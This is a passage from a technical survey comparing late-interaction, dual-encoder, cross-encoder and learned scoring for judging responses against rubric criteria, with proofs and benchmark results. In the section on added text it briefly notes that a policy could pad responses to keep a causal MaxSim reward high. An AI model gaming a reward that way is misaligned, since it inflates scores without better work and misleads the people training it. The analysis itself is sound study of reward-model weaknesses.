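3. The dot product of a clause vector and a feature vector is 1/(2m) if the response satisfies that alternative and −1/(2m) if it doesn't. For features that the clause doesn't list, it is 0.
4. The best match for a clause is therefore 1/(2m) if the response satisfies at least one alternative. Otherwise it is 0, because features from other clauses are always available as a match.
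5. The average over the clauses is 1/(2m) if the response satisfies all of them. If it fails any, the average is at most (m − 1)/m times that.

With m clauses, the gap between passing and failing responses is at least 1/(2m²), which is 0.125 for two clauses and 0.005 for ten. The gap shrinks as m grows because each clause makes up only 1/m of the average and because a clause vector of length one has to spread over 4m² alternatives. For three clauses with three alternatives each, the same construction gives a larger gap of 0.19.

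The lower bound for a single vector comes from the sign-rank of the table. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that when clauses have 4m² alternatives, no weighted sum of products of fewer than m features gets every verdict right. Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov proved in 2010 that the sign-rank of a table built from these clauses is exponential in m, so using another kind of vector doesn't avoid the problem.

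The constants are far too large for the theorem to apply directly to a real rubric. Even with two clauses, the construction uses 772 million features, and late interaction stores a vector for each. The Ω also leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified, so the theorem doesn't show whether 1,024 dimensions are too few for criteria with three or five clauses. Agarwal and colleagues built a shopping benchmark from smaller criteria of the same form, but *NeoMME* (2026), a paper on an encoder for text and images, cautions that such constructions and synthetic tests don't show that late interaction is better on every task.

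The theorem also requires every verdict to be correct. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the exponential gap remains if a small share of verdicts may be wrong. In their hard case, failures are very rare among random checklists, since a response fails a clause only by missing all 4m² alternatives. With two clauses, a scorer that always answered yes would be wrong on only one pair in 32,768. Tolerating mistakes is meaningful here only if the rare failures are given extra weight, as the definition by Bindua and colleagues allows.

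Splitting the requirement into separate criteria removes the need for a larger representation here too, as it does for "most of list A and most of list B". One response vector with N entries is then enough for all m clauses, and the thresholds replace the maximum used in MaxSim.

### Copying MaxSim scores with one vector

Other theorems address how closely a dot product can reproduce MaxSim scores. Search engineers care about this because fast search methods for single vectors already exist.

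*MUVERA* (Dhulipala, Hadian and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for converting a set of vectors into one long vector. The method divides the space into regions with random planes, so that similar vectors usually fall into the same region. For each region, the criterion's long vector contains the sum of the criterion vectors there, and the response's long vector contains the average of the response vectors there. If a region has no response vector, the method uses the nearest one. The dot product of the two long vectors then matches each criterion vector with response vectors close to it, which approximates MaxSim.

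Let T be the number of vectors per text, and let ε be the allowed error in the average MaxSim score per criterion vector, which lies between −1 and 1. The single vectors in *MUVERA* then need a length of

T^O(1/ε²)

*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) proves that some collections of texts need single vectors of length at least (ε²T)^Ω(1/ε), even if the vectors are chosen with full knowledge of the collection. A month later, *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (Jayaram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) raised the exponent from the order of 1/ε almost to the order of 1/ε². An automated system based on Google's Gemini models found the proof, and the four researchers verified it. Jayaram notes that the conference version of *MUVERA* was wrong to claim an exponent of 1/ε,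 and the newer lower bound rules that claim out.

These results are about reproducing score values, and the same cases can be easy when only the order of the scores matters. In Jayaram's hard case, each criterion is "at least one of these conditions holds". MaxSim gives the same score whether one condition holds or ten. A weighted sum gives a higher score for ten, so a dual encoder needs many extra products to make the scores equal. But ranking the responses only requires both scores to be higher than the score when no condition holds. Agarwal and colleagues show that one entry per feature is enough for that.

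Jayaram also gives a method that approximately preserves orderings when the criterion has a single vector. It raises the similarities to a high power before adding them, so the largest dominates the sum. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.35 and 0.006 at the tenth power. A power of a dot product is a dot product of longer vectors, whose entries are products of the original entries. These vectors have length T^O(ln(1/ε)/ε), which is shorter than the *MUVERA* bound but still impractical for small ε.

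Search systems accept rough approximations and correct them afterwards. In *LEMUR*, Jääsaari, Hyvönen and Roos (2026) train a small network to predict MaxSim scores for a fixed collection, with 2,048 numbers per document. They use the predictions only to choose candidates, then compute exact MaxSim scores for those. A reward model has less need for the approximation because it scores a known batch of responses, and the 480 million dot products for 1,000 responses and 20 criteria are feasible to compute exactly. The lower bounds show that a dual encoder can't efficiently imitate late interaction in every case. However, they measure error relative to MaxSim's scores, and MaxSim can also be wrong about a criterion.

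### Negation and added text

MaxSim can miss violations of criteria that forbid something. Suppose a criterion vector has −1 in the coordinate for "uses medical jargon" and 0 elsewhere. A letter that gives the dose and uses jargon has two feature vectors, whose dot products with the criterion vector are 0 and −1. MaxSim takes the larger one, so the letter scores 0, the same as it would without the jargon. The construction by Agarwal and colleagues avoids this by giving every absent feature its own vector. But a text has no token for something it leaves out, so an encoder would have to record the absence in the vectors of other tokens.

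Killingback and colleagues study this limit in *Quantifying and Expanding the Theoretical Capacity of Late-Interaction Retrieval Models* (2026). They first prove that MaxSim can exactly reproduce any dot product between vectors without negative entries, with storage in proportion to the number of non-zero entries. A response with 50 out of a million possible features then needs only about 50 short vectors. According to the newsletter *Why Late-Interaction Retrieval Is Strictly More Expressive* (2026), the proof turns each entry into three numbers and uses a quadratic to pick out the matching ones. For instance, let feature j in the response have the vector (1, j, j²) and feature i in the criterion have (1 − i², 2i, −1). Their dot product is

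1 − (i − j)²

This is 1 if the features are the same and at most 0 if they differ. An extra vector of zeros in the response keeps unmatched features from scoring below 0. With a million features, though, some entries reach 10¹², so this version needs far more precision than a system would normally store.

When some entries are negative, the maximum can miss the match that should lower the response's score. Killingback and colleagues prove that MaxSim can't reproduce dot products with negative entries using the same compact storage. Their alternative, Signed MaxSim, finds the best match and then applies the minus sign, so the letter with jargon scores −1. On synthetic search queries consisting only of negations, Signed MaxSim raised ranking quality from 0.008 to 0.788 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers reports that it performed about as well as ordinary MaxSim on standard search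 data.

A trained model can even reward what a criterion excludes. Ali, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) found in *EXCISE* that when a query asks for X but not Z, MaxSim promotes documents about Z, because the query's word for Z still adds to the score when it matches a document. They trained two small modules to identify the excluded topic from the query, and added a rule that demotes documents matching it. This raised a measure of success on exclusion queries from 0.058 to 0.691 without changing the stored vectors. It also did better than fine-tuned cross-encoders, which process the query and document together, so joint encoding doesn't guarantee good handling of exclusion.

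MaxSim is also biased toward long texts. In a causal encoder, each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so adding sentences at the end leaves all the earlier vectors unchanged. Edy, Conti and Macé (2026) point out in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* that each query vector's best match can then only improve or stay the same. A policy trained against such a score could add sentences to the end of every response without losing reward.

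They tested this with 649 queries and 56,718 passages. With a causal late-interaction model, longer passages almost always harmed the ranking more, while a causal model with one vector per text showed no significant length bias. In bidirectional encoders, later text changes the earlier vectors, so adding text can lower a score. Two bidirectional late-interaction models still ranked exceptionally long passages too high. These two models were much smaller than the causal ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

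### Counts, weights and relations

MaxSim uses only the best match for each criterion vector, so it ignores how many good matches there are. For the criterion "names at least three side effects", a letter naming one can score as high as a letter naming five, unless the encoder has already put the count into a token's vector. Edy and colleagues checked whether search models lose useful information by ignoring the similarities below the maximum. For 201 queries on which a model had failed, they compared all the token similarities of the right passage with those of wrong passages. Averaged over the datasets, the similarities below the maximum showed no pattern that would have helped. But the models were built for MaxSim, and few search queries depend on a count.

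MaxSim also gives every criterion token the same weight. In "states the dose in milligrams", the word "in" counts as much as "milligrams". *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) describes adding 129 parameters to learn how important each query token is.

Relations within a response are harder to recover. "Aspirin in the morning, statin in the evening" and "statin in the morning, aspirin in the evening" contain the same words. If each token's vector depended only on the word itself, the two responses would have the same vectors, and MaxSim would score them equally on every criterion. To distinguish them, the vector for "morning" has to record which medicine it belongs to. Transformer encoders can do this, but they encode the response without the criterion, so the relations they record can't depend on it. Ji and colleagues prove that if the encoder has no information about word order, ColBERT can't represent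 any score that depends on it. They write that it is an open question whether ColBERT can approximate every continuous score once the encoder has that information.

### A learned comparison

LITE, a design by Ji and colleagues, replaces MaxSim's fixed rule with a trained network. It puts the dot product of every criterion token with every response token in a table. One small network processes each row, another processes each column, and a weighted sum then gives the score. Because these networks receive all the similarities, they can learn to count matches or lower the score for forbidden ones. They can also use word order, because each token has a fixed position in the table.

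They prove that LITE can represent any continuous score with two vectors per text, even though its networks then receive only four dot products. Suppose the criterion encoder compresses its text into one number, u, and the response encoder compresses its text into another, v. If the criterion's vectors are (u, 0) and (0, 1) and the response's are (1, 0) and (0, v), the four dot products are u, 0, 0 and v. The networks therefore receive both codes and can compute any function of them.

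In the example, the two codes amount to complete copies of the texts, so the networks must do all the joint processing. The theorem lets the networks be as wide as necessary, so it doesn't guarantee that a comparison using little compute is enough. It also bounds only the average squared error over all inputs. A scorer can satisfy that bound and still be badly wrong about a small group of responses, which is a concern if optimisation pushes the policy towards producing them.

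Ji and colleagues also prove a limit for dual encoders. If each text has L tokens of P numbers each, there is a continuous score that no dual encoder with fewer than P × L dimensions can match with an average squared error below 1/20. For 200 tokens of 768 numbers, the threshold is 153,600 dimensions. However, the theorem treats tokens as arbitrary lists of real numbers. In practice, tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so they contain much less information.

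Using MS MARCO, a large collection of web search queries, Ji and colleagues trained all the designs to imitate a cross-encoder. They measured how near the top each one placed the right passage, on a scale from 0 to 1. The dual encoder scored 0.355, ColBERT 0.383, LITE 0.393 and a cross-encoder of similar size 0.395. A version of LITE with 50 vectors per passage instead of 200 scored 0.391. A year later, *PyLate* (2025) described a training library for which learned scoring was still only planned.

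LITE almost matched the cross-encoder on the kind of data used for training, but the cross-encoder did better on 12 of 14 other search datasets, which neither model had trained on. The difference was largest on ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument to a given argument. The cross-encoder scored 0.519 there, and LITE scored 0.424. LITE can in principle approximate any continuous score, so its weaker results are likely due to the limited size of its networks and what they learned from the training data.

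## Retrieval experiments that compare the designs

The designs perform fairly similarly on ordinary web search, as Ji and colleagues' MS MARCO results showed. Such data contains few of the patterns that the proofs show to be hard, so researchers have built tests around those patterns. The performance gaps are much larger on these tests, and researchers disagree about whether the vectors or the training cause them.

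Most of these tests report recall, the share of the relevant documents that a system places among its top results. The cutoff is the first 100 results for recall@100 and the first two for recall@2.

### LIMIT

Weller and colleagues built LIMIT as a plain-English version of the all-pairs pattern. Each document lists things an invented person likes, such as quokkas and apples. Each query asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two people do. The 1,000 queries use nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs among 46 people. The full version has 50,000 documents, and all but those 46 are wrong for every query. Random likes bring every list to the same length, just under 50 items.

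The table gives recall in per cent, with each dual encoder at its full vector length.

| System | Design | Recall@2, 50,000 profiles | Recall@100, 50,000 profiles | Recall@2, 46 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic | dual encoder | 0.4 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | dual encoder | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| E5-Mistral | dual encoder | 1.3 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemini Embedding | dual encoder | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
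| GritLM | dual encoder | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Promptriever | dual encoder | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | late interaction | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | keyword matching | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

No dual encoder reached 20% recall@100 on the full version. On the 46-profile version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, read every profile and query in a single prompt and answered all 1,000 queries correctly. This is joint reading, but it isn't a matched comparison with the encoders, because Gemini is a far more capable model and could also compare the profiles with one another.

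BM25, an old method, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It also encodes the two texts separately, using very long vectors with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. So separate encoding can nearly solve LIMIT if the query and the profile use the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%.

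### Vector length or training

Weller and colleagues attribute the failures to vector length. Cutting Promptriever's vectors from 4,096 entries to 32 lowers its recall@100 on the full version from 18.9% to 0.1%. But Qwen3, whose vectors also have 4,096 entries, reached only 4.8%. Freely optimised vectors need only 12 entries for the 46 profiles, and the polynomial construction needs 5.

*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the 5-dimensional construction that too few dimensions can't be why current models do poorly on LIMIT. *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues) proves that the number of dimensions needed to pick out any k documents grows with k but not with the size of the collection. This result holds for dot products, distances and cosine similarity.

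To test whether training, rather than length, explained the failure, Weller and colleagues fine-tuned a dual encoder on 2,000 similar examples about other items. Its recall@10 on the test queries rose to 2.8% at most. When they trained it on the test queries themselves, recall reached 99.8%. They concluded that the models didn't fail merely because the data was unfamiliar.

S and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different model, a small version of Qwen3. They fine-tuned it on 848 queries about other items, and its recall@10 rose from 1% to 40%. Agarwal and colleagues cite this study as showing that fine-tuning can recover much of the gap.

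The increase is less impressive than it looks, because only 46 of the 50,000 profiles are correct answers to any query. A model can improve a lot by learning to rank those 46 first every time. If it ordered them at random, it would score 4% at recall@2, 22% at recall@10 and 100% at recall@50. S and colleagues also split the original 1,000 queries into 800 for training and 200 for testing. On those 200, the fine-tuned model scored 5%, 18% and 100%, close to the scores from random ordering.

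With the 848 separate queries, the model scored 12%, 40% and 100%, so it had apparently learned some real matching as well. In another experiment, S and colleagues trained the model on the test queries but with 50,000 new profiles, so it couldn't memorise which profiles were right. It then found 19% of the right profiles in its first two results, up from 1% originally, but most of the gap remained.

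After fine-tuning on the 848 queries, the late-interaction model reached 100% recall@2. It also kept its other abilities, with recall@100 on MS MARCO falling only from 83% to 82%, while the dual encoder's fell from 63% to 38%.

Some of the late-interaction model's original errors came from the wording of the items. "Iced tea" and "black tea" share a word, and tokenisers split many other items into several pieces. S and colleagues replaced the items with dissimilar nouns, each a single token. Without fine-tuning, the late-interaction model's recall@2 rose from 27% to 97%, while the dual encoder's rose from 0.8% to 2.2%.

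Wikum and colleagues later fine-tuned encoders on 700 of the LIMIT queries and tested them on the other 300. All 46 profiles that were correct answers appeared in the training data. A larger Qwen3 model got every training query right but found only 6.8% of the correct profiles for the new queries. GTE-ModernColBERT, which uses late interaction, found 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues suggest that late interaction does better here because it can match a word in the query directly to the same word in the profile. A dual encoder has to learn how each item affects the vector of a whole profile, and training on "apples" may teach it little about "quokkas".

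### Why more documents make the task harder

S and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the number of wrong documents, or distractors. They explain it with a simplified model in which every item has a random vector of length one. A profile's vector is the sum of its n items' vectors, scaled to length one, and a query has the same vector as its target item.

In D dimensions, a profile that contains the item scores about 1/√n on average. The other profiles score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√D. The gap, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

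G = (1/√n) / (1/√D) = √(D/n)

With 48 items and 1,024 dimensions, G is 4.6. The right profiles score 0.144 on average, and the wrong ones score around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.031. The highest score among the wrong profiles is typically about 0.07 in the small version, which has 44 of them, and about 0.13 in the large version, which has 50,000. The scores of the right profiles vary too, so roughly a third fall below 0.13. The same encoder would therefore make few errors on the small version and many on the large one.

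With 4,096 dimensions, the highest score among 50,000 wrong profiles drops to about 0.07, and errors become very rare. A dual encoder that worked like this would solve LIMIT, but real ones with 4,096 dimensions are far from doing so. One likely reason is that their vectors for different items are too similar. Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In the small Qwen3 model, however, S and colleagues measured angles of 33° between "black tea" and "iced tea" and 62° between "feta cheese" and "wrestling".

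MaxSim keeps the items separate. In the simplified model, the matching item scores 1 however many other items the profile lists, and G falls with the square root of log n instead of the square root of n. A long response with many features resembles a profile with 48 items, because each feature accounts for only a small part of the response's single vector.

The effect also occurs with real text. S and colleagues added about a million web passages to SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, and the dual encoder's recall@10 dropped by roughly 20%.

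### Requests with several requirements

A LIMIT query is a request for one item, whereas Agarwal and colleagues built ANDOR, a shopping benchmark, from compound requests of the kind their theorem covers. Each query lists accepted values in seven to nine categories. For example, a query might be for clothing in black, cream, brown or purple, made of denim, polyester, satin or chiffon, with similar lists for the other categories. A product is correct only if it has an accepted value in every category. Each query has two correct products among 50,000.

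Most of the wrong products are near misses. Agarwal and colleagues made 26,780 that fail exactly one of a query's categories, and another 12,000 that fail two or three. A near miss always has some value in the category it fails, such as "hiking" where the query accepts only "office" or "beach", so counting the categories a product has values in doesn't expose it. It may also have several accepted values in another category. If a score just adds up the matches, the extra matches can make up for the failed category.

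Three models were fine-tuned on 800 queries with five to seven categories and tested on queries with seven to nine. When the test queries accepted an average of 3.5 values per category, GTE-ModernColBERT reached 91% recall@100, while the dual encoders from Qwen3 and Snowflake reached 67% and 68%. With 11.5 accepted values per category, recall fell to 25% for GTE-ModernColBERT, 18% for Qwen3 and 14% for Snowflake.

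These models differ in more than the number of vectors. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also tested Jina Embeddings v4, a model that can produce either one vector of 2,048 numbers for a text or one vector of 128 numbers for each token. They fine-tuned both outputs together on the same data, starting from the same weights. Pooled over all their settings, the many-vector output led as follows:

| Results counted | Lead of many vectors over one vector |
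|---|---|
| first 2 | 105% |
| first 10 | 84% |
| first 100 | 62% |

The many-vector output found about twice as many of the right products in its first two results as the single-vector output. Training the two outputs separately, each with its own settings, barely changed these ratios. Even with fine-tuning, the single vector did only about as well in the first two results as the many-vector output did without it.

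This is the best-controlled evidence of an advantage for late interaction, but the two designs still store different amounts. For a 200-token product description, the many-vector output stores 25,600 numbers, 12.5 times as many as the single vector, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of keeping tokens apart from the benefit of storing more numbers. The single vector is also long enough in principle, since with two correct products per query, 5 dimensions would allow perfect rankings if one could choose the vectors freely.

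Late interaction did poorly on the broadest queries too, partly because of its training. When Agarwal and colleagues trained GTE-ModernColBERT on queries with 9.5 accepted values per category instead of 5.5, its recall@100 rose from 17% to 33% on the broadest test queries and fell by about 3 points on the narrowest. They didn't test a model that reads the query and document together, so we don't know how much that would help.

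Splitting a nine-part request into nine criteria can avoid much of this difficulty, so ANDOR's results mainly apply to rubrics that put several requirements into one criterion.

### Negation and instructions

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tests whether retrieval systems can account for negation. Each test case has two documents that differ only in a negation, and two queries, one for each document. The system must rank the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Cross-encoders did best, followed by late-interaction models, and dual encoders were among the worst. Most systems did no better than guessing, and many did worse. A model that doesn't account for the negation ranks the documents in the same order for both queries, so it always ranks them incorrectly for one query.

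*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen et al., 2025) repeated the experiments with newer models. Language models that read the query and the candidate documents in one prompt did best, but still worse than people. Fine-tuning on *NevIR* didn't reliably help with ExcluIR, a test in which queries ask for one thing but exclude another. Only models that read the query and documents together did reasonably well on both tests.

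*FollowIR* (Weller, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tests retrieval models with long instructions that describe which documents count as relevant. It changes an instruction so that some documents no longer qualify, then measures whether the system ranks them lower. Most retrieval models used the instructions for keywords and largely missed the conditions. A language model that read each document together with the query and the instruction improved considerably after fine-tuning, but so did Promptriever, a dual encoder trained on queries with instructions.

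Promptriever's encoder reads the instruction together with the query, so it can adjust the query's vector to a new condition. The document's vector stays the same, so Promptriever can't recover a detail that the document encoder didn't preserve. A reward model that encodes responses separately has the same limitation when someone adds a criterion after the response vectors have been stored.

### Capacity and generalisation

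Menon and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual gap between dual encoders and cross-encoders comes more from generalisation than from capacity, because dual encoders overfit to accidental correlations. They proposed distillation, which trains the dual encoder to imitate a cross-encoder's scores. Yes-or-no labels mark all wrong documents the same, while the cross-encoder's scores also show how wrong each one is.

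Cross-encoders have since become common teachers for faster models. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026), a paper on recommendation, lists this as one of their two usual roles, alongside ranking. But distillation doesn't remove the gap. Ji and colleagues trained a dual encoder with a cross-encoder as its teacher, and it still scored 0.04 lower than the cross-encoder of similar size.

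Comparing a model's performance on training queries and new queries can distinguish the two explanations. If the vectors lacked capacity, the model would do badly even on the queries it trained on. The dual encoders that Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned on BRIGHT did very well on their training queries and badly on new ones, which fits Menon and colleagues' explanation.

On FiQA, a set of questions about finance, the small dual encoder DistilBERT recovered only 22% of the right documents for its own training queries. Its document vectors would have allowed 99.5%, but training failed to find query vectors that fit them. Neither a lack of capacity in the vectors nor overfitting explains this result.

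Late interaction generalises poorly on BRIGHT as well. Across its 12 datasets, GTE-ModernColBERT averaged 90% on training queries and 18% on new ones. On BRIGHT and seven datasets from BEIR, a collection of varied search tasks, the larger Qwen3 model beat GTE-ModernColBERT on 16 of 19 datasets, and GTE-ModernColBERT beat DistilBERT on 14. The Qwen3 model is much larger than the other two, which may explain its lead. BRIGHT's questions often share few words with the right documents, so late interaction benefits less from the word matching that helped it so much on LIMIT. Its large advantage on LIMIT may therefore not carry over to criteria such as "explains why the treatment is urgent", which a response can meet in many different words.

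### Cross-encoders that do no better

Search systems commonly use a dual encoder to find candidates and a cross-encoder to rank them. *EidosDoc* (2026) describes such a system for answering questions about documents. The cross-encoder reranks the dual encoder's top 50 candidates, which raises recall@3 from 82% to 94%. Joint reading helps, for example, with a question about a "feather score threshold". The answer is a table cell that contains only "4.5", and the surrounding text calls it a "severe lesions threshold".

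This is the usual result, but it depends on the task and the model. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) compares dual encoders and cross-encoders built on the same base models. Each model rated how similar questionnaire items were, and the researchers used the ratings in regressions. They expected cross-encoders to do better because these models read both items together.

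With MiniLM-L6, a small base model, the cross-encoder's ratings had no significant effect in either German or English, while the dual encoder's ratings had some of the strongest effects in the study. With another base model, the two designs were about equal on German items, explaining 28% and 29% of the variation, but the cross-encoder was clearly better on English items. The study concludes that the better design may depend on the combination of base model, fine-tuning and language.

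The ability to compare two texts word by word is therefore of little use if the training doesn't teach the right comparison. The questionnaire task is also relatively favourable to dual encoders, because many of them learn overall similarity in meaning during training, and a single vector can summarise the meaning of a short item. Judging whether a response meets a criterion is a different task from measuring similarity. The criteria "gives the dose as 500 mg" and "gives the dose as 250 mg" are very similar, but a response that states one dose can meet only one of them.

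### From queries to criteria

A search query resembles a criterion because both describe a condition that some texts meet and others don't. But a search engine succeeds if a few good documents appear near the top, even if it misses many others, whereas a reward model's score matters for every response used in training.

Recall is also a poor guide to the accuracy of individual verdicts. On the 46-profile version of LIMIT, Promptriever finds 54% of the right profiles in its first two results. If a system counted those two results as "yes" and the rest as "no", about 96% of its verdicts would be correct. But a system that always answered "no" would score about the same, since only two of the 46 profiles are right. Verdict accuracy is much more informative when 400 of 1,000 responses meet a criterion, because always answering "no" is then correct only 60% of the time.

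Satisfaction matrices also have more overlap than ordinary search data. For each query, Weller and colleagues add up how much its set of right documents overlaps with every other query's set. This total averages 28 on LIMIT and less than 0.6 on four other search datasets. It would be about 4.8 for a rubric with 20 criteria that each apply independently to 40% of the responses. Weller and colleagues suspect that more overlap makes a dataset harder for dual encoders, but they haven't proved it.

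Most documents in a search collection have nothing to do with the query, so a rough idea of the topic is enough to reject them. Responses to the same prompt, however, usually share a topic and differ in details, such as a dose or a missing warning. The near misses in ANDOR and the document pairs in *NevIR* are therefore closer than the average search result to what a reward model has to tell apart. Reinforcement learning with 16 responses per prompt has few distractors, so the effect that S and colleagues describe should be weaker there than in a search over 50,000 documents. It would matter more in best-of-N with a large N, where one bad response with an unusually high score is enough to displace a good one.

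## Experiments on answers, options and rubrics

In late 2026, several groups published models that choose between written answers without generating text. Some match an exam question with its options, and others match an answer by a student or a language model with the levels of a rubric. Both tasks are closer to reward modelling than web search is.

### The Contrastive Language Model

Developers use the term "decision model" for a model that takes a situation and a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer. TypeSafe AI's commercial model Jev started the trend in September 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes the Contrastive Language Model (CLM) as an open alternative from researchers at Stanford and NVIDIA.

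CLM is a dual encoder built on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, whose weights stay frozen. Two small trained networks, f and g, turn Qwen's internal states for the question and for each option into vectors. The score of option cₖ for question x is

sₖ = τ · cos(f(x), g(cₖ))

The factor τ, which is at most 100, spreads out the cosines, since these can only lie between −1 and 1. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

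pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

With this design, the model has to encode the right answer in the question's vector without access to the options. For "What is the capital of France?", it can encode something like "Paris". That doesn't work for "Which of these statements about muscle fibres is true?", because the answer depends on which statements are listed.

### Reading the question with the options

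*FunDM* (Panchal, 2026) compares CLM with a joint model of the same name that uses the same frozen Qwen3-8B. The joint model reads the question and all the options in one prompt. It takes Qwen's internal state at the end of each option and at the position where the answer would begin, and reduces each state to 128 numbers. An option's score is the dot product of its vector with the answer position's vector, divided by a constant. Like CLM, FunDM ends by comparing two vectors, but Qwen has already read the question when it computes the option's state.

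The table gives accuracy in per cent on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Panchal made the fine-tuned version of CLM by training its two small networks further on questions from the same pool of about 38,000 that FunDM used.

| Benchmark | CLM | CLM, fine-tuned | FunDM | Full Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 18.0 | 18.2 | 42.6 | 45.1 |
| MMLU | 35.8 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.8 | 38.6 | 83.4 | 85.6 |
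| CommonsenseQA | 38.9 | 42.6 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| PIQA | 60.9 | 61.0 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
| HellaSwag | 42.3 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 82.7 |
| WinoGrande | 48.2 | 49.9 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| BoolQ | 76.4 | 81.9 | 86.5 | 87.0 |
| Mean | 44.3 | 46.4 | 74.7 | 75.7 |

CLM does no better than guessing on WinoGrande, where the task is to choose which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. Its best result is on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, where the fine-tuned version comes within 5 points of FunDM. The passage and the question form one input, and the options are always "no" and "yes". Separate encoding loses little here, probably because the model reads everything specific to the case together. A reward model would have the same advantage if it read the response with the criterion and compared the result with stored vectors for "met" and "not met".

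The table doesn't isolate the effect of encoding, because the models also learned from different targets. FunDM learned to reproduce the probabilities that the full Qwen model gives to the option letters, whereas CLM learned from correct answers. Panchal also trained an earlier joint model on correct answers, and it averaged 54.6% over the eight benchmarks. A separate-encoding model with new networks of CLM's shape, trained on the same questions, averaged 35.7%. That 19-point difference is about half of FunDM's 39-point lead over the separate-encoding model. The other half appeared only after Panchal also changed the training target, the prompt and the layer that supplies the vectors.

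A smaller experiment on MMLU-Pro comes closer to isolating the effect of the encoding. Panchal used correct answers to train three kinds of head on top of Qwen, each with three ways of encoding the options. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over three runs. Most questions have about ten options, so guessing would score a little over 10%.

| Head | Option alone | Question with one option | Question with all options |
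|---|---|---|---|
| FunDM | 16.0 | 34.2 | 31.7 |
| FunDM with an extra layer | 15.9 | 36.6 | 33.2 |
| Same shape as CLM's | 16.3 | 36.9 | 32.7 |

Reading the question together with the option raised accuracy by 16 to 21 points, while the choice of head changed it by less than 3. The head with CLM's shape gained as much as the others, so that head's design doesn't explain CLM's low scores.

Seeing the other options did not improve accuracy further. Qwen was 3 to 4 points more accurate when it read each option in its own copy of the question than when it read all the options in a single list, but the separate copies took 842 tokens per question, compared with 180 for the list. This suggests that reading each criterion with the response matters most for a reward model, and that reading the whole rubric at once mainly saves computation.

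### What else differed in the comparison

The vectors for options encoded alone came from CLM's own software. For both kinds of joint reading, Panchal took the vectors from marked positions at the end of each option in a formatted prompt. The separate and joint conditions therefore differed in text format and in where the vector was taken, as well as in encoding.

Prompts can have large effects on accuracy with both separate and joint encoding. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, kept the encoding separate and raised one model's accuracy on validation questions from 37.5% to 50.1% just by wrapping each text in a short prompt. With joint encoding, a clearer prompt raised the full Qwen model's accuracy from 57.0% to 74.4% on the questions Panchal used for validation. Better prompts might therefore recover some of what CLM loses on MMLU-Pro, but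 Panchal didn't test this.

CLM's embeddings can also contain information that its own comparison fails to use. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) gave CLM text descriptions of program files and asked whether each file was malicious. CLM scored a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one 72% of the time. When they trained new heads for this one question on CLM's embeddings of the files, the figure rose to 99%, so the embeddings contained almost everything needed for the verdict.

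This experiment is consistent with the earlier point that training can fit a head to one fixed requirement, while a criterion written later depends on a general comparison. It doesn't compare separate with joint encoding.

### Options known in advance

CLM can be faster than joint reading only if the options are known beforehand. On 500 MMLU-Pro questions, Panchal measured 14.1 questions per second for CLM when all the options were new, compared with 21.0 for FunDM. For each question, CLM has to encode the question and about ten short texts, while FunDM needs one pass and uses only 24 of Qwen's 36 layers. With all option vectors stored in advance, CLM reached 31.7 questions per second, not counting the time it took to compute those vectors.

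The benefit of storing options depends on how much of the text can be processed in advance. On PIQA, it raised CLM's speed from 31.0 to 140.3 questions per second, far above FunDM's 48.3. On BoolQ, it raised CLM's speed only from 15.8 to 19.6, and FunDM was still faster at 25.9. Almost all the text in BoolQ is in the passages, which CLM still has to read.

A reward model that stores only its criteria is more like the BoolQ case. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses and 20 criteria, storing the criteria saves just 20 short passes out of 1,020, and most of the saving comes from reusing the response vectors.

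### One base model with different designs

In *MetaEncoder*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a more closely matched comparison at Meta. They adapted pre-trained language models of six sizes, each in three ways: as a dual encoder, a cross-encoder, and a model that reads all the options and picks a letter. They trained the models on 10 million pairs of requests and answers, then tested them on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions.

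The cross-encoder was the most accurate at every size. The dual encoder beat the letter-picking model at the two smallest sizes and did about as well at the others.

However, the dual encoder's request included the full list of options, so the request vector could already reflect a comparison between them. Only the option vectors were separate. When Cheng and colleagues removed the list from the request, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they checked. Their dual encoder was competitive only because one side read the question and the options together.

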